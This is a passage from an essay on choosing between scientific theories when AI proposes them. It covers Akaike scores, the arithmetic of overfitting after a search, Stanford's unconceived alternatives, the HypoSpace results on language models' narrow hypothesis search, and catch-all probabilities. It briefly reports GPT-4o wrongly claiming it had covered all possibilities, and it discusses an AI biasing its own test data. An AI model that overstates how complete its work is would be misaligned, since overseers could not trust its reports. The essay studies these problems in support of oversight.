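While theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer one for other reasons. In a 1977 essay, the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the standard list of what makes a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Accuracy is fit to data, so the other four are the theoretical virtues that might favor one theory over another that fits equally well. Kuhn thought that scientists could share the list and still disagree, because they apply and weight the criteria differently.

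Philosophers disagree about whether the virtues make a theory more likely to be true or only more convenient. Tulodziecki argues that settling this would not often help us choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well. A conspiracy theory may lack the virtues, but every serious contender in a real scientific controversy has some of them, which is partly why people take it seriously. Whether a virtue favours one side depends on the case.

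Simplicity has the best mathematical argument behind it, which the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave in 1994. Suppose a scientist fits a model with k adjustable numbers, or parameters, to measurements that contain random error. The best-fitting version will match some of the error as well as the real pattern. This is overfitting, and it makes the model look better than it is, because the errors in new data will be different. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had worked out how much to subtract:

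$$\text{score}=\ln P(\text{data}\mid\text{best-fitting version})-k$$

The score estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. Statisticians usually multiply it by −2, so that lower is better. In a large sample, fitting one parameter to random error raises the log-likelihood of the old data by about a half on average and lowers that of new data by about a half. The log-likelihood of the old data therefore overstates how well the model will predict new data by about 1 for each parameter.

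If two models both have a log-likelihood of −50, but one has 3 parameters and the other has 6, their scores (log-likelihood minus number of parameters) are −53 and −56. The simpler model should therefore do better on new data by about 3 units of log-likelihood, meaning it should give a new data set of the same size about 20 times the probability (e³ ≈ 20). The model with 6 parameters would need a log-likelihood of −47 to match the simpler model's score.

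A false model can predict better than a more accurate one, so the factor of 20 is not the odds that the simpler model is true. If the true curve bends very slightly and the measurements are rough, a straight line may predict new measurements better than a model that allows for a bend, because the bend is too small to estimate well. The line would deserve its higher score even though it is false. The argument also applies only to new data like the old, not to temperatures or energies where nobody has measured anything.

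Akaike's result also doesn't apply to structure that makes no difference to the data. Suppose a Newtonian model with 3 parameters is given an absolute velocity for the universe. A velocity has three components, so the new model has 6 parameters, but its log-likelihood is exactly the same. The formula would score the new model 3 points lower, which would be a mistake, because Akaike's result assumes that the data can determine each parameter, and no data can determine the absolute velocity. There may be good reasons to drop it, but predictive accuracy isn't one of them, since both models make the same predictions.

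Forster and Sober hoped to extend their argument to cases such as the choice between Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy and Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. *Model Selection*, a draft book chapter on the Akaike criterion, objects that simplicity in those systems did not depend on random error in the measurements. It argues that no universal principle favours simple theories, and that an appeal to simplicity stands in for background facts about the case. If so, an AI that recommends a theory because it is simple should be able to name those facts. It often can when fitting a curve to noisy data, but quantum gravity has no noisy data to overfit, and it is hard to think what the facts would be.

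### What a fit is worth after a search

Someone can overfit by adjusting one theory to the data, or by trying a great many theories and keeping the one that fits. AI makes the second kind of overfitting much easier.

Suppose an AI tries 1,001 theories, one true and 1,000 false. The true one is certain to fit the data, and each false one has a 1% chance of fitting by luck. About 10 false theories will fit along with the true one, so a theory that fits has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being true. With 10,000 false theories, the chance would be about 1 in 101.

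Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The fit has a probability of 1 if a theory is true and 0.01 if it is false, so the Bayes factor is 100, which is strong evidence. But each theory started with odds of 1 to 1,000, so one that fits ends with odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. If the AI had tried only one theory and there had been good independent reasons to give it even odds, the same fit would have raised its probability to about 99%. A report that gives only the successful theory and its fit omits the starting odds, so readers can't tell whether the theory's probability is closer to 9% or 99%.

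The fact that the search found some theory that fits is even weaker evidence. If each of 1,000 false theories has an independent 1% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. The AI would almost certainly have had a theory to report even if the true one had not been on its list.

Overseers should count distinct theories, because an AI's suggestions often overlap. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a test of 12 leading models from four companies. On one set of materials-science problems, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones, and ten hypotheses from ten different models to 3.6. If the 1,000 false theories were 100 theories in ten wordings each, only about one false theory would fit, and a fitting theory would be true about half the time. But such a narrow search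 is also less likely to include the true theory. Agreement among ten models is also much weaker support for a theory than agreement among ten independent opinions.

A new test can rule out most of the remaining false theories. If the true theory is certain to pass and each false one has a 1% chance, then on average only 0.1 of the false theories among the 11 or so survivors will pass, so a theory that passes is true about 10 times in 11. This works only if the new test differs enough from the earlier ones, because a false theory that resembles the true one over the range already measured will probably pass another test in that range.

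### Prediction and accommodation

The new test is a prediction, whereas the original fit was an accommodation, meaning that the theorist already had the data when choosing the theory. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether predictions count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. The economist John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill. He thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the order of events, makes the theory more credible.

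Keynes's explanation agrees with the arithmetic of the search. The likelihood of the data under a theory does not depend on when somebody thought of the theory, so neither does the Bayes factor. The prior does differ, since it is low for one candidate among a thousand and higher for a theory with independent support.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already known, is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and then accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of the data. If an overseer can see both theories and calculate their Akaike scores, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie did not.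 If the overseer cannot see the theories or does not know how the two scientists chose them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and the overseer has no such evidence about Annie.

Overseers of AI may often have a theory too complicated to assess and an incomplete record of how the AI found it. As a precaution, they can hold back some data from the AI and test the theory on them. But as with the problems in Raju's physics test, only data that are unpublished or newer than the AI's training are safe to use.

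Data can also support one part of a theory without supporting the rest. The philosopher John Worrall points out that the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports the version of the wave theory with that wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to believe the wave theory. The white spot supports the wave theory itself, because it follows from the theory without any value being fitted to the data. The same question arises for Chandrasekaran's black hole entropy, which matches a coefficient that Sen had already published. The match is stronger evidence if the theory could have given no other value than if the collaboration tried several versions until one agreed.

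A prediction can also succeed just because many different ones were made. If 1,024 programs each register a different forecast of ten coin tosses, one of them is certain to get all ten right. An overseer who hears only about that program will think it remarkable. The record therefore needs to include the number of predictions, counting those that failed, as well as the number of theories.

Accommodation has one advantage over prediction, which is that data collected before a theory was proposed are less likely to have been manipulated in its favour. Someone who has committed to a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. An AI that proposes a theory, runs the experiment and analyses the data could bias the results in the same way, so someone else should hold the test data and score the prediction.

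## Is the true theory likely to be one nobody has proposed, and can AI find it?

The search example assumed that one of the 1,001 theories the AI tried was true, but a real list may not include the true theory. Kyle Stanford built an argument on this point in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* and called it the problem of unconceived alternatives. These are serious rival theories that fit the evidence but that nobody has yet formulated.

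### Stanford's argument

The argument starts from inference by elimination, in which scientists list the possible explanations, refute all but one and accept the one left. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four, the fifth is guilty, provided nobody else could have done it. A scientist who eliminates rival theories needs a similar assurance that the true theory was on the list.

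Stanford also argues from history that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they already had and that later scientists accepted. Today's scientists are probably no better at this, he reasons, so they are probably missing such theories too. He concludes that where we have good reason to doubt that our list of theories is complete, we should use the best one as a tool without believing it. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, quotes him as applying this to "virtually all" fundamental theories about remote parts of nature.

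According to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. One reply is that today's theories are much more accurate. That reply is less effective against Stanford's argument, which is about theorists rather than theories. Stanford (2015) argues in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* that it is hard to believe today's scientists are more creative than the most ingenious of their predecessors.

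Bas van Fraassen had made a related objection in 1989. *Presume It Not*, by Novick and Scholl, divides the reasoning he criticized into three steps: scientists develop a set of hypotheses, rank them by how well they explain the evidence, and infer that the top one is probably true. If the true hypothesis was never in the set, even a perfect ranking only identifies the best of a bad lot. An AI may rank twenty theories perfectly and recommend the top one, but an overseer can't tell from the ranking whether the twenty included the true theory. Van Fraassen relied on the possibility that scientists had missed something, and Stanford later tried to show that they usually do.

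### What Darwin, Galton and Weismann overlooked

His main evidence is three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin published the first, pangenesis, in 1868. He supposed that every cell in the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules, which circulate, multiply and collect in the reproductive organs. He thought parents pass gemmules to their offspring, and the gemmules direct the offspring's growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents and how changes acquired during life could be inherited, as Darwin thought they could. It also explained why some animals regrow lost limbs and why an ancestor's trait can reappear generations later.

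In Darwin's theory of pangenesis, a parent's features help cause the child's. Darwin overlooked the possibility that both have a common cause, hereditary material that shaped the parent and that the parent passed on. If so, a blacksmith's strong arms make no difference to his children. Modern genetics is a common-cause theory. Novick and Scholl add that Darwin did not see such theories as serious rivals even when Francis Galton presented him with one.

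Galton wrongly assumed that each unit of heredity takes effect automatically, and did not consider that its effect might depend on other units. He was also wrong to assume that the hereditary material itself grows into the organs it encodes. August Weismann, the third theorist, thought that cells become different because they receive different parts of the hereditary material. He did not conceive of a way for both a skin cell and a nerve cell to contain a full copy. Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, says all three men missed gene regulation, the process that determines which genes are active in a cell.

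Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis" in print, but he wrote privately to the botanist Joseph Hooker that he felt sure someone would revive it if it failed. Readers of the published wording alone would have underestimated how much he believed it. This is one reason for an overseer to ask for probabilities as well as cautious language.

Other biologists were less impressed. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that pangenesis brought together more facts than earlier theories, but he and the Italian botanist Federico Delpino both pointed out that nobody had shown that gemmules existed. Novick and Scholl argue that biologists have long wanted a *vera causa*, or true cause. This requires evidence that a proposed cause exists and can produce the effect, beyond the fact that it would explain the effect.

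Biologists eventually had such evidence for DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues used DNA from a dangerous strain of bacteria to give a harmless strain the capsule that makes the bacteria dangerous, and the change was heritable. Critics suspected that traces of protein in the extract were responsible, so biochemists purified the DNA until it contained at most 0.02% protein. It still worked, and an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein stopped it from working. One sceptic then suggested that the DNA only protected an active protein. The remaining alternatives were much narrower than before, and further experiments could test them.

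An AI's claim about what a gene does can meet this standard, because an experimenter can remove the gene and see what happens. Chandrasekaran's theory of quantum gravity can't meet it yet, since nobody can make a controlled change to the quantum state of spacetime.

### Does the history support the conclusion?

Ruhmkorff's main objection is that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford looked at three theories that biologists have since given up. Such theories have successors, and in most cases nobody had thought of the successor when they accepted the original. The three theories also dealt with the same phenomena, so at most one could have survived. A fair sample would include theories that have lasted, but neither side can use those, because Stanford can't name the rivals that today's scientists have missed and his opponents can't assume that there are none.

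The number of serious theories that a field allows also matters. If there are only five and scientists have refuted four, the fifth is probably true, and each refutation brought them closer to it. If there are 500, refuting four brought them very little closer. In either case, historians would find that scientists had overlooked theories that were proposed later, so the historical record barely favours one number over the other (a Bayes factor of about 1). Ruhmkorff thinks that anyone who fully believes the only remaining theory still needs a reason to think that no serious rival is missing. He does not conclude that our theories are true.

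In *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Frost-Arnold says some of the best historical evidence against believing our theories does not support Stanford's argument, because it comes from cases where scientists already knew of the theory that was later accepted, as with the particle and wave theories of light. An overseer should therefore also worry about theories that have been proposed but ranked too low.

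Magnus questions whether the unconceived theories were really as well supported as the accepted ones. In 1785, every observation fitted special relativity as well as it fitted Newton's mechanics, because nobody had measured anything moving fast enough to show a difference. But a physicist at the time would have had no reason to take relativity seriously. In Bayesian terms, the two theories had equal likelihoods but very different priors. I think Magnus is right that the physicist would have been reasonable to believe Newton. But the physicist would still have been wrong, and an overseer who has to rely on a theory also cares whether it is true.

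### Do scientists now search better?

Another reply is that science has improved. Muntean quotes the philosopher Michael Devitt as arguing that scientific methods have steadily improved over recent centuries, with the help of new technology, and that this is why our theories are more successful. Devitt still takes the historical case seriously, and in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?* (Devitt, 2009) he recalls having called the pessimistic induction "the most powerful argument against scientific realism".

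Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber similarly argue that a scientific community can come up with ideas that individual scientists miss. Three biologists missed ideas that others supplied within decades, and today's scientific communities are much larger and better connected. Stanford answers that elimination works only if scientists come close to exhausting the serious possibilities, so searching better is not enough.

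He also argues that science has become worse at producing radically new theories. Many early scientists were wealthy amateurs who could work on whatever they liked. In the nineteenth century science became a profession, so a scientist's income began to depend on colleagues' opinions. After the Second World War, governments began paying for particular projects that other scientists had approved in advance. More recently, large projects have put many junior researchers to work on a senior scientist's ideas, so a senior scientist who takes a risk also risks the junior researchers' careers.

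Stanford cites figures from the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. The median researcher with a PhD received a first major grant at age 36 in 1980 and at 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17% in 2003. He also cites an experiment in which reviewers gave higher ratings to fictitious medical studies that supported conventional treatments, even though the evidence for the unconventional ones was equally strong.

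The experiment is good evidence of a bias, at least in medicine. The grant figures are weaker evidence, because they measure the age of researchers and not the originality of their ideas. Some caution is also sensible if most radical proposals are wrong. Stanford admits it is hard to weigh these changes against the advantages of size, though he thinks the evidence as a whole shows that science has become more vulnerable. I think he has shown why a bigger community might not search more widely, but not that today's community searches less widely than Darwin's did.

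### Do parts of old theories survive?

In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) accepts that scientists overlook good theories but calls Stanford's problem a "red herring". He thinks the important question is whether some parts of our theories will survive when better ones replace them. J. J. Thomson, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge, and physicists still do.

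Stanford replies that it is easy to see afterwards which parts of a theory lasted. The argument he is answering is useful only if we can tell now which parts will last. Chakravartty suggests that we can trust the properties we know how to manipulate. Experimenters have used negative charge to move things around in predictable ways for more than a century, and it is hard to imagine a future theory without anything like it.

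This is a good answer for electrons, but it doesn't help with a theory that has never guided an experiment. Nobody has manipulated anything specific to Chandrasekaran's theory or string theory. Parts of such a theory may turn out to last, but nobody can identify them yet.

Stanford's argument is therefore strongest when a theory's main support is that it explains things better than the known rivals, when nobody can manipulate the causes it proposes, and when we have no reason to think there are only a few serious theories. Quantum gravity fits this description, and it would not be surprising if nobody has written down the true theory. The danger of having missed the true theory is smaller in much of molecular biology.

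### Would an AI think of what people miss?

AI could weaken Stanford's argument, which is about human theorists and their institutions. An AI agent has no career to protect, and a day of its work on an unfashionable idea costs relatively little. A funding agency that would never pay a young physicist to work on a strange theory for five years might let a thousand agents try.

Spelda and Stritecky propose using AI to search the possibilities that people leave out because of how human minds work (*What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*). They had in mind generative adversarial networks, which pair two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial data, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish that data from real data. Both improve until the discriminator does no better than chance. If the generator has learned the real pattern, it can produce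 possible observations that nobody has made, and a theorist can use these to look for gaps in a theory.

The training rewards the generator for making data that look like the evidence, so it may reproduce what scientists already have, as Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge. They also say that mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing only a few kinds of output, always occurs to some degree. Even a perfect generator would produce only possible data, and someone would still have to think of the theory.

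There is better evidence that AI can find things people have missed. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs that design physics experiments. In 2017, one program led to the discovery of a new way to entangle photons (link their quantum states). Krenn and two physicists later used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, a task hundreds of researchers had worked on for decades. The AI found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than the human ones. After half a year of study, the physicists still did not understand the overall idea behind them.

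These programs had a great advantage because they could use known physics to calculate how well a design would work. A program can try millions of designs and keep the best. It can't score theories of quantum gravity this way, because there is no accepted theory to score them with. The designs show that human experts miss good ideas even in a field they know well, and that machines can find some of them. Krenn and Champion also warn that AI scientists could develop systematic blind spots of their own.

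### How widely do language models search?

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HypoSpace* with three tasks, using problems that have several correct answers. The problems are small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the data, so the team knew exactly which ones a model had missed.

- **Causal graphs.** The model learns which parts of a small network respond when someone disturbs one part. It has to propose diagrams of what causes what.
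- **Block stacks.** The model sees from above which squares of a grid have blocks on them. It has to propose three-dimensional arrangements in which no block floats. If three squares are occupied and stacks can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities.
- **Gene rules.** The model sees whether each parent has a trait and whether the offspring has it. It has to propose logical formulas connecting them, such as "the mother has it and the father does not".

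The team usually asked for as many proposals as there were hypotheses that fit the data. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the data, uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal, and recovery is the share of all the fitting hypotheses that the model found. Suppose ten hypotheses fit and a model makes ten proposals. Eight of the proposals fit, but they cover only four different hypotheses, and the other two are wrong and differ from each other. Validity is then 80%, uniqueness 60% and recovery 40%.

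The team tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives each model's percentage recovery at the hardest of the three standard levels for each task and on a set of real genetic data.

| Model | Causal graphs | Block stacks | Gene rules | Yeast genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 48.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 47.4 | 85.7 |
| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 36.5 | 100 |
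| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 36.0 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 23.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 0 |

Validity alone is misleading. On the causal graphs, 73% of GPT-4o's proposals fitted the data, but it found only 7% of the graphs that fitted, because it kept repeating itself. The best three models had almost perfect scores on the first two tasks, so the team gave them larger versions, with 160 causal graphs and 125 block arrangements. Every proposal still fitted, but the share of fitting answers the models found fell to between 58% and 72% for the graphs and between 65% and 79% for the blocks.

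On the gene rules, the models tended to propose short formulas. At the hardest level, none found a fitting formula with four or five logical operators. In a separate test, the team gave three models one observation that 40 formulas fitted. Gemini found 23, Grok 22 and GPT-4o 9. GPT-4o stopped because, according to its own reasoning, it had covered all the possibilities. An overseer should give little weight to a model's statement that it has considered every alternative.

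However, the gene rules make the models look worse than they are. Each of the two parents either has the trait or lacks it, which gives four combinations and only 2⁴ = 16 rules with different predictions. One observation rules out half of them. The 40 formulas therefore express at most 8 different rules, and at least 32 are rewordings. HypoSpace counts "both parents have the trait" and "it is false that either parent lacks it" as two hypotheses, but a biologist who had thought of one would gain little from the other.

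The real data came from experiments in which geneticists disabled six yeast genes, one at a time and in seven pairs, and recorded whether the yeast survived. Chen and colleagues removed the names of the genes and asked the models for logical rules that fitted the results. They write that the narrow searching persists in these data, but the best models didn't show it, and the weak ones failed at fitting the data. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every rule, two other models found six-sevenths of them, and the remaining three found none that fitted. The percentages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only about seven rules to find.

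Much stronger models have appeared since and may do better on all of these tasks, though the leading models in the 2026 materials-science test still repeated themselves.

HypoSpace also gives the models the vocabulary they need, so every answer is a combination of known parts. By contrast, nobody had told Darwin that heredity might involve a common cause. A model that finds all 160 causal graphs might still be unable to think of a new kind of cause.

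### Why more samples may not help

It might seem that a model will find everything if it makes enough proposals. Chen and colleagues show why this can take an impractical number. Suppose a model draws hypotheses at random from those that fit, each time with the same probabilities. A few favourites, K of them, have a combined probability of α. The average number of different hypotheses that it finds in N draws is then at most

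$$K+N(1-\alpha)$$

The model can find at most K favourites. On average, N(1 − α) of the draws produce something other than a favourite, and each can add at most one new hypothesis.

Suppose 1,000 hypotheses fit the data, and the model gives 99% of the probability to 5 of them. In 1,000 draws, it will propose at most 5 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 15 different hypotheses on average. Drawing 10,000 times would raise this limit only to 105. If the true hypothesis is one of the other 995, and these share the remaining 1% equally, it has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 draws. The model's validity would still be 100%, because every hypothesis it proposed would fit the data.

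Changing the probabilities helps far more than adding draws. If the favourites had half of the total probability, the limit for 1,000 draws would be 505. In experiments, too, extra draws alone did little. When Chen and colleagues allowed three times as many proposals on the gene rules, Claude's recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points, GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 and Gemini's fell by 9.9. Making the models' choices more random did not reliably help either.

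They also asked the models for formulas of each length in turn. Grok then found 17% of the long formulas, up from none. But GPT-5's overall recovery rate fell by 8 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 19, because these two models made fewer proposals for the short formulas or handled the instruction badly. A person can ask directly for a kind of hypothesis that a model avoids, but only if they already have that kind in mind.

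The limit applies to independent draws. A model that sees its earlier proposals and avoids them can do better. HypoSpace gave the models a history of their proposals, but the models still repeated themselves.

### What Good–Turing estimation can tell an overseer

In real science nobody has the full list, so an overseer can't calculate recovery, but they can count how often an AI's proposals repeat. If an AI has made 1,000 proposals and nearly all of them came up many times, it will probably produce few new ones, whereas if most came up only once, it can probably produce more.

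Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War, found a simple way to make this precise. Good published it in 1953. Count the hypotheses that came up exactly once in N draws, and call that number f₁. Then

$$\text{probability that the next draw is new}\approx\frac{f_1}{N}$$

To see why this works, take a hypothesis that the model proposes with probability p. The chance that it comes up exactly once in N draws is Np(1 − p)<sup>N−1</sup>. Dividing by N gives p(1 − p)<sup>N−1</sup>, the chance that the first N − 1 draws miss the hypothesis and the Nth produces it. Adding this over all hypotheses gives the chance that the Nth draw is new.

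In the example with 5 favourites, about 10 of the other hypotheses will come up once in 1,000 draws. The estimate is 10/1,000, or 1%, which is almost exactly right. An overseer can use this estimate to decide whether to keep asking the same model for proposals. Before calculating it, someone has to decide which proposals count as the same hypothesis. If every rewording counts as new, the AI will never seem to run out of ideas.

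The estimate is a poor guide to how many hypotheses are left. A 1% chance of something new could come from one hypothesis or from a thousand very unlikely ones. The estimate also doesn't account for hypotheses that the model would never propose. Suppose that only 100 of the 995 other hypotheses share the 1%, and the model would never propose the remaining 895. After 1,000 draws, the record will look nearly the same as before, with about 9 hypotheses that came up once. After 100,000 draws, the model will almost certainly have produced all 105 hypotheses it can, and the estimate will be close to zero. The overseer could easily conclude that the search was complete, even though 895 hypotheses that fit the data had never appeared.

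The Good–Turing estimate is the chance that this model will propose something new, so a low estimate also does not mean that the true theory is probably on the list. It does not measure the chance that every theory stated so far is false, which philosophers call the probability of the catch-all hypothesis. If Darwin had answered "pangenesis" every time someone asked him in 1868 how heredity works, the Good–Turing estimate for his next answer would have been zero, even though pangenesis was wrong.

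Asking other models helps if they propose hypotheses that the first one never does. In the materials-science test, though, asking ten models instead of one added little.

### AI and the range of research

Using AI also affects which theories people consider. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the research that used AI covered a range of topics that was about 4.6% narrower, and scientists following up on it engaged with one another's work 22% less.

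Individual scientists therefore have a good reason to use AI even if science as a whole becomes narrower. This resembles Stanford's complaint about grants, where researchers' individually sensible choices mean that fewer people try anything strange. The team attributes the narrowing to AI drawing scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

A narrowing of 4.6% is small, and scientists who choose to use AI may differ from others in ways that also affect their topics. Most of this research used AI to analyse data, so it does not show what will happen as AI systems propose more of the theories. The number of papers in high-energy theory is growing quickly, although quantum gravity has hardly any data. Whether that growth makes the true theory easier to find depends on what the papers contain, because a thousand variations on string theory would raise the count as much as a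 thousand new approaches.

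## How much probability should be kept for theories nobody has stated?

If the true theory may be missing from an AI's list, the probabilities of the theories on the list should add up to less than 1. The remainder belongs to the catch-all hypothesis, that every theory stated so far is false. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about how large this remainder should be and how evidence should change it.

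### Why nobody can compute its likelihood

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for the catch-all, meaning the probability of the evidence if every stated theory is false. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum, in a textbook chapter on prior probabilities, gives the example of general relativity. The theory makes definite predictions about experiments, but it is unclear what an experimenter should expect if the theory is false. The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all the unstated theories:

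$$P(E\mid C)=P(E\mid T_1)\,P(T_1\mid C)+P(E\mid T_2)\,P(T_2\mid C)+\dots$$

Here C is the catch-all and T₁, T₂ and so on are the unstated theories. Some would make the evidence certain and others impossible. Calculating the average would require a list of the theories scientists have not thought of, with a probability for each. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the problem "utterly intractable", because solving it would mean predicting the future of science.

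The difficulty disappears when people know all the possibilities, which they don't for theories of gravity. If a patient must have one of four infections, "not the first" means one of the other three, and a doctor can average their likelihoods.

Suppose an AI gives theory H₁ a prior of 50% and theory H₂ a prior of 30%, and keeps 20% for the catch-all. It then receives data that have a probability of 0.9 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂. If x is the catch-all's unknown likelihood, the posterior for H₁ is

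$$P(H_1\mid E)=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.3\times0.1+0.2x}=\frac{0.45}{0.48+0.2x}$$

| Catch-all's likelihood (x) | H₁ | H₂ | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 5% | 27% |

Since x is at most 1, the posterior for H₁ is at least 66%. The AI would also get 94% if it left out the catch-all and split all the probability between H₁ and H₂ in the same 5 to 3 ratio. An AI that reports 94% has therefore assumed, explicitly or not, that the true theory is on its list.

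If the unstated theories predict each new result as well as H₁ does, more data of the same kind can't raise the probability of H₁ above 71%. The probability of H₂ will fall towards zero, but the odds of H₁ against the catch-all will stay at 5 to 2. If Stanford is right that there is probably an unstated theory at least as good as the best stated one, the catch-all should start with about the same probability as H₁, and H₁ then can't rise above about 50%.

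A precise, surprising prediction does better. If H₁ correctly predicts a measurement to six digits, most unstated theories would have given a different number, so x should be tiny. But some unstated theories may be successors of H₁ that agree with it almost everywhere, as general relativity agrees with Newton's theory about most orbits. The precise successes of Newton's theory were strong evidence against nearly every possible rival, but not against general relativity, which later replaced it.

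### "Something else"

*The “catch-all” factor* (2015), a blog post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, reprints a discussion among statisticians first published in 1962. In it, George Barnard said that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". He thought this would work as long as people could honestly tell themselves that "something else" was improbable.

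Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Even a list of every possible temperature would leave out some possibilities, because californium might turn straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually as glass does. A Bayesian can still calculate probabilities for the melting point, assuming there is one.

Barnard asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian, answered that a posterior only compares the hypotheses people have suggested, and that he would add a brilliant new one if somebody thought of it tomorrow. Maurice Bartlett objected that its probability would then be zero one day and not the next. Lindley said he had been keeping a probability of ε for other hypotheses all along. Barnard replied that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance", since mathematicians usually use ε for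 a very small number and this one could be anything up to 1.

Barnard's most useful point for an overseer is that two equal probabilities may not deserve equal confidence, because each depends on the list of alternatives considered. Suppose a statistician gives a one-third probability that a certain penny is fair, after considering some alternatives, and later gives the same figure for another penny after considering different ones. Barnard saw no reason to treat the two pennies alike. Similarly, an AI that reports 94% for a theory of a disease and 94% for a theory of gravity has not shown that they deserve equal confidence, since its list of disease theories may be much more likely to include the true one.

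Lindley said he would bet at the same odds on both pennies. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition turns out to be false. That makes the two figures equivalent for a gambler, who gets the stake back when the truth is "something else", but not for a health ministry, which can't undo treatment it has given patients based on a theory.

### Comparing only the stated theories

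Salmon avoids the catch-all by comparing two theories instead of calculating the probability of either one. The catch-all appears only in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the same for H₁ and H₂, so it cancels when one posterior is divided by the other. In the example, the odds of H₁ against H₂ are 0.45 to 0.03, or 15 to 1, whatever x is.

His example from astronomy also shows the limits of this method. Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which was certain if Copernicus was right that the planets go round the Sun, and impossible in Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. But if the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, and nobody could see them do so. Copernicus's supporters had to suppose that the stars were enormously far away, which looked like an excuse. In Tycho Brahe's system, the Sun goes round a stationary Earth and the other planets go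 round the Sun. It made both observations certain. Anyone who compared only Copernicus with Ptolemy would have found infinite odds for Copernicus and not noticed that a third system fitted the observations better. (The stars really are that far away, but astronomers did not measure the shift until the 1830s.)

If the odds of H₁ over H₂ are 15 to 1, H₁ could have a probability of 94%. The same odds also hold if H₁ has a probability of 1.5%, H₂ has 0.1%, and the catch-all, that both are wrong, has 98.4%. Mayo objects that a comparison can favour one hypothesis over another even when there is no good evidence for either. A comparison is enough for an AI choosing which of two theories to develop further, but a ministry deciding whether to rely on H₁ also needs to know how probable it is that both theories are wrong.

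### Keeping a reserve

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony included the catch-all in his 1970 account of scientific reasoning as a mark of open-mindedness, but advised against giving it a numerical probability. His central rule was that any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to have a chance of acceptance once the evidence is in. He later defended this rule against the philosopher Paul Teller in *Vindication*.

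Teller complained that "seriously proposed" was vague. Shimony answered that a proposal is serious if someone makes it in circumstances that have led to good guesses in the past. He preferred to apply this test broadly, so that a person without credentials could qualify by meeting the same standards.

The vagueness matters more when an AI proposes the theories. The probabilities of rival theories cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can each have a prior of 1%, but an AI could write 1,000 in an afternoon. By Shimony's criterion, whether those theories are serious proposals depends on how often earlier theories that the AI produced in the same way turned out well.

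Giving a new theory a prior means taking probability that was already assigned elsewhere. In 1992 John Earman discussed taking it from the probability reserved for unstated theories and leaving the other theories' priors unchanged.

Suppose that someone proposes H₃, which gives the data in the example a probability of 0.99, and that the overseer moves half of the catch-all's 20% prior to it. The posterior for H₁ becomes

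$$\frac{0.45}{0.48+0.1\times0.99+0.1x}$$

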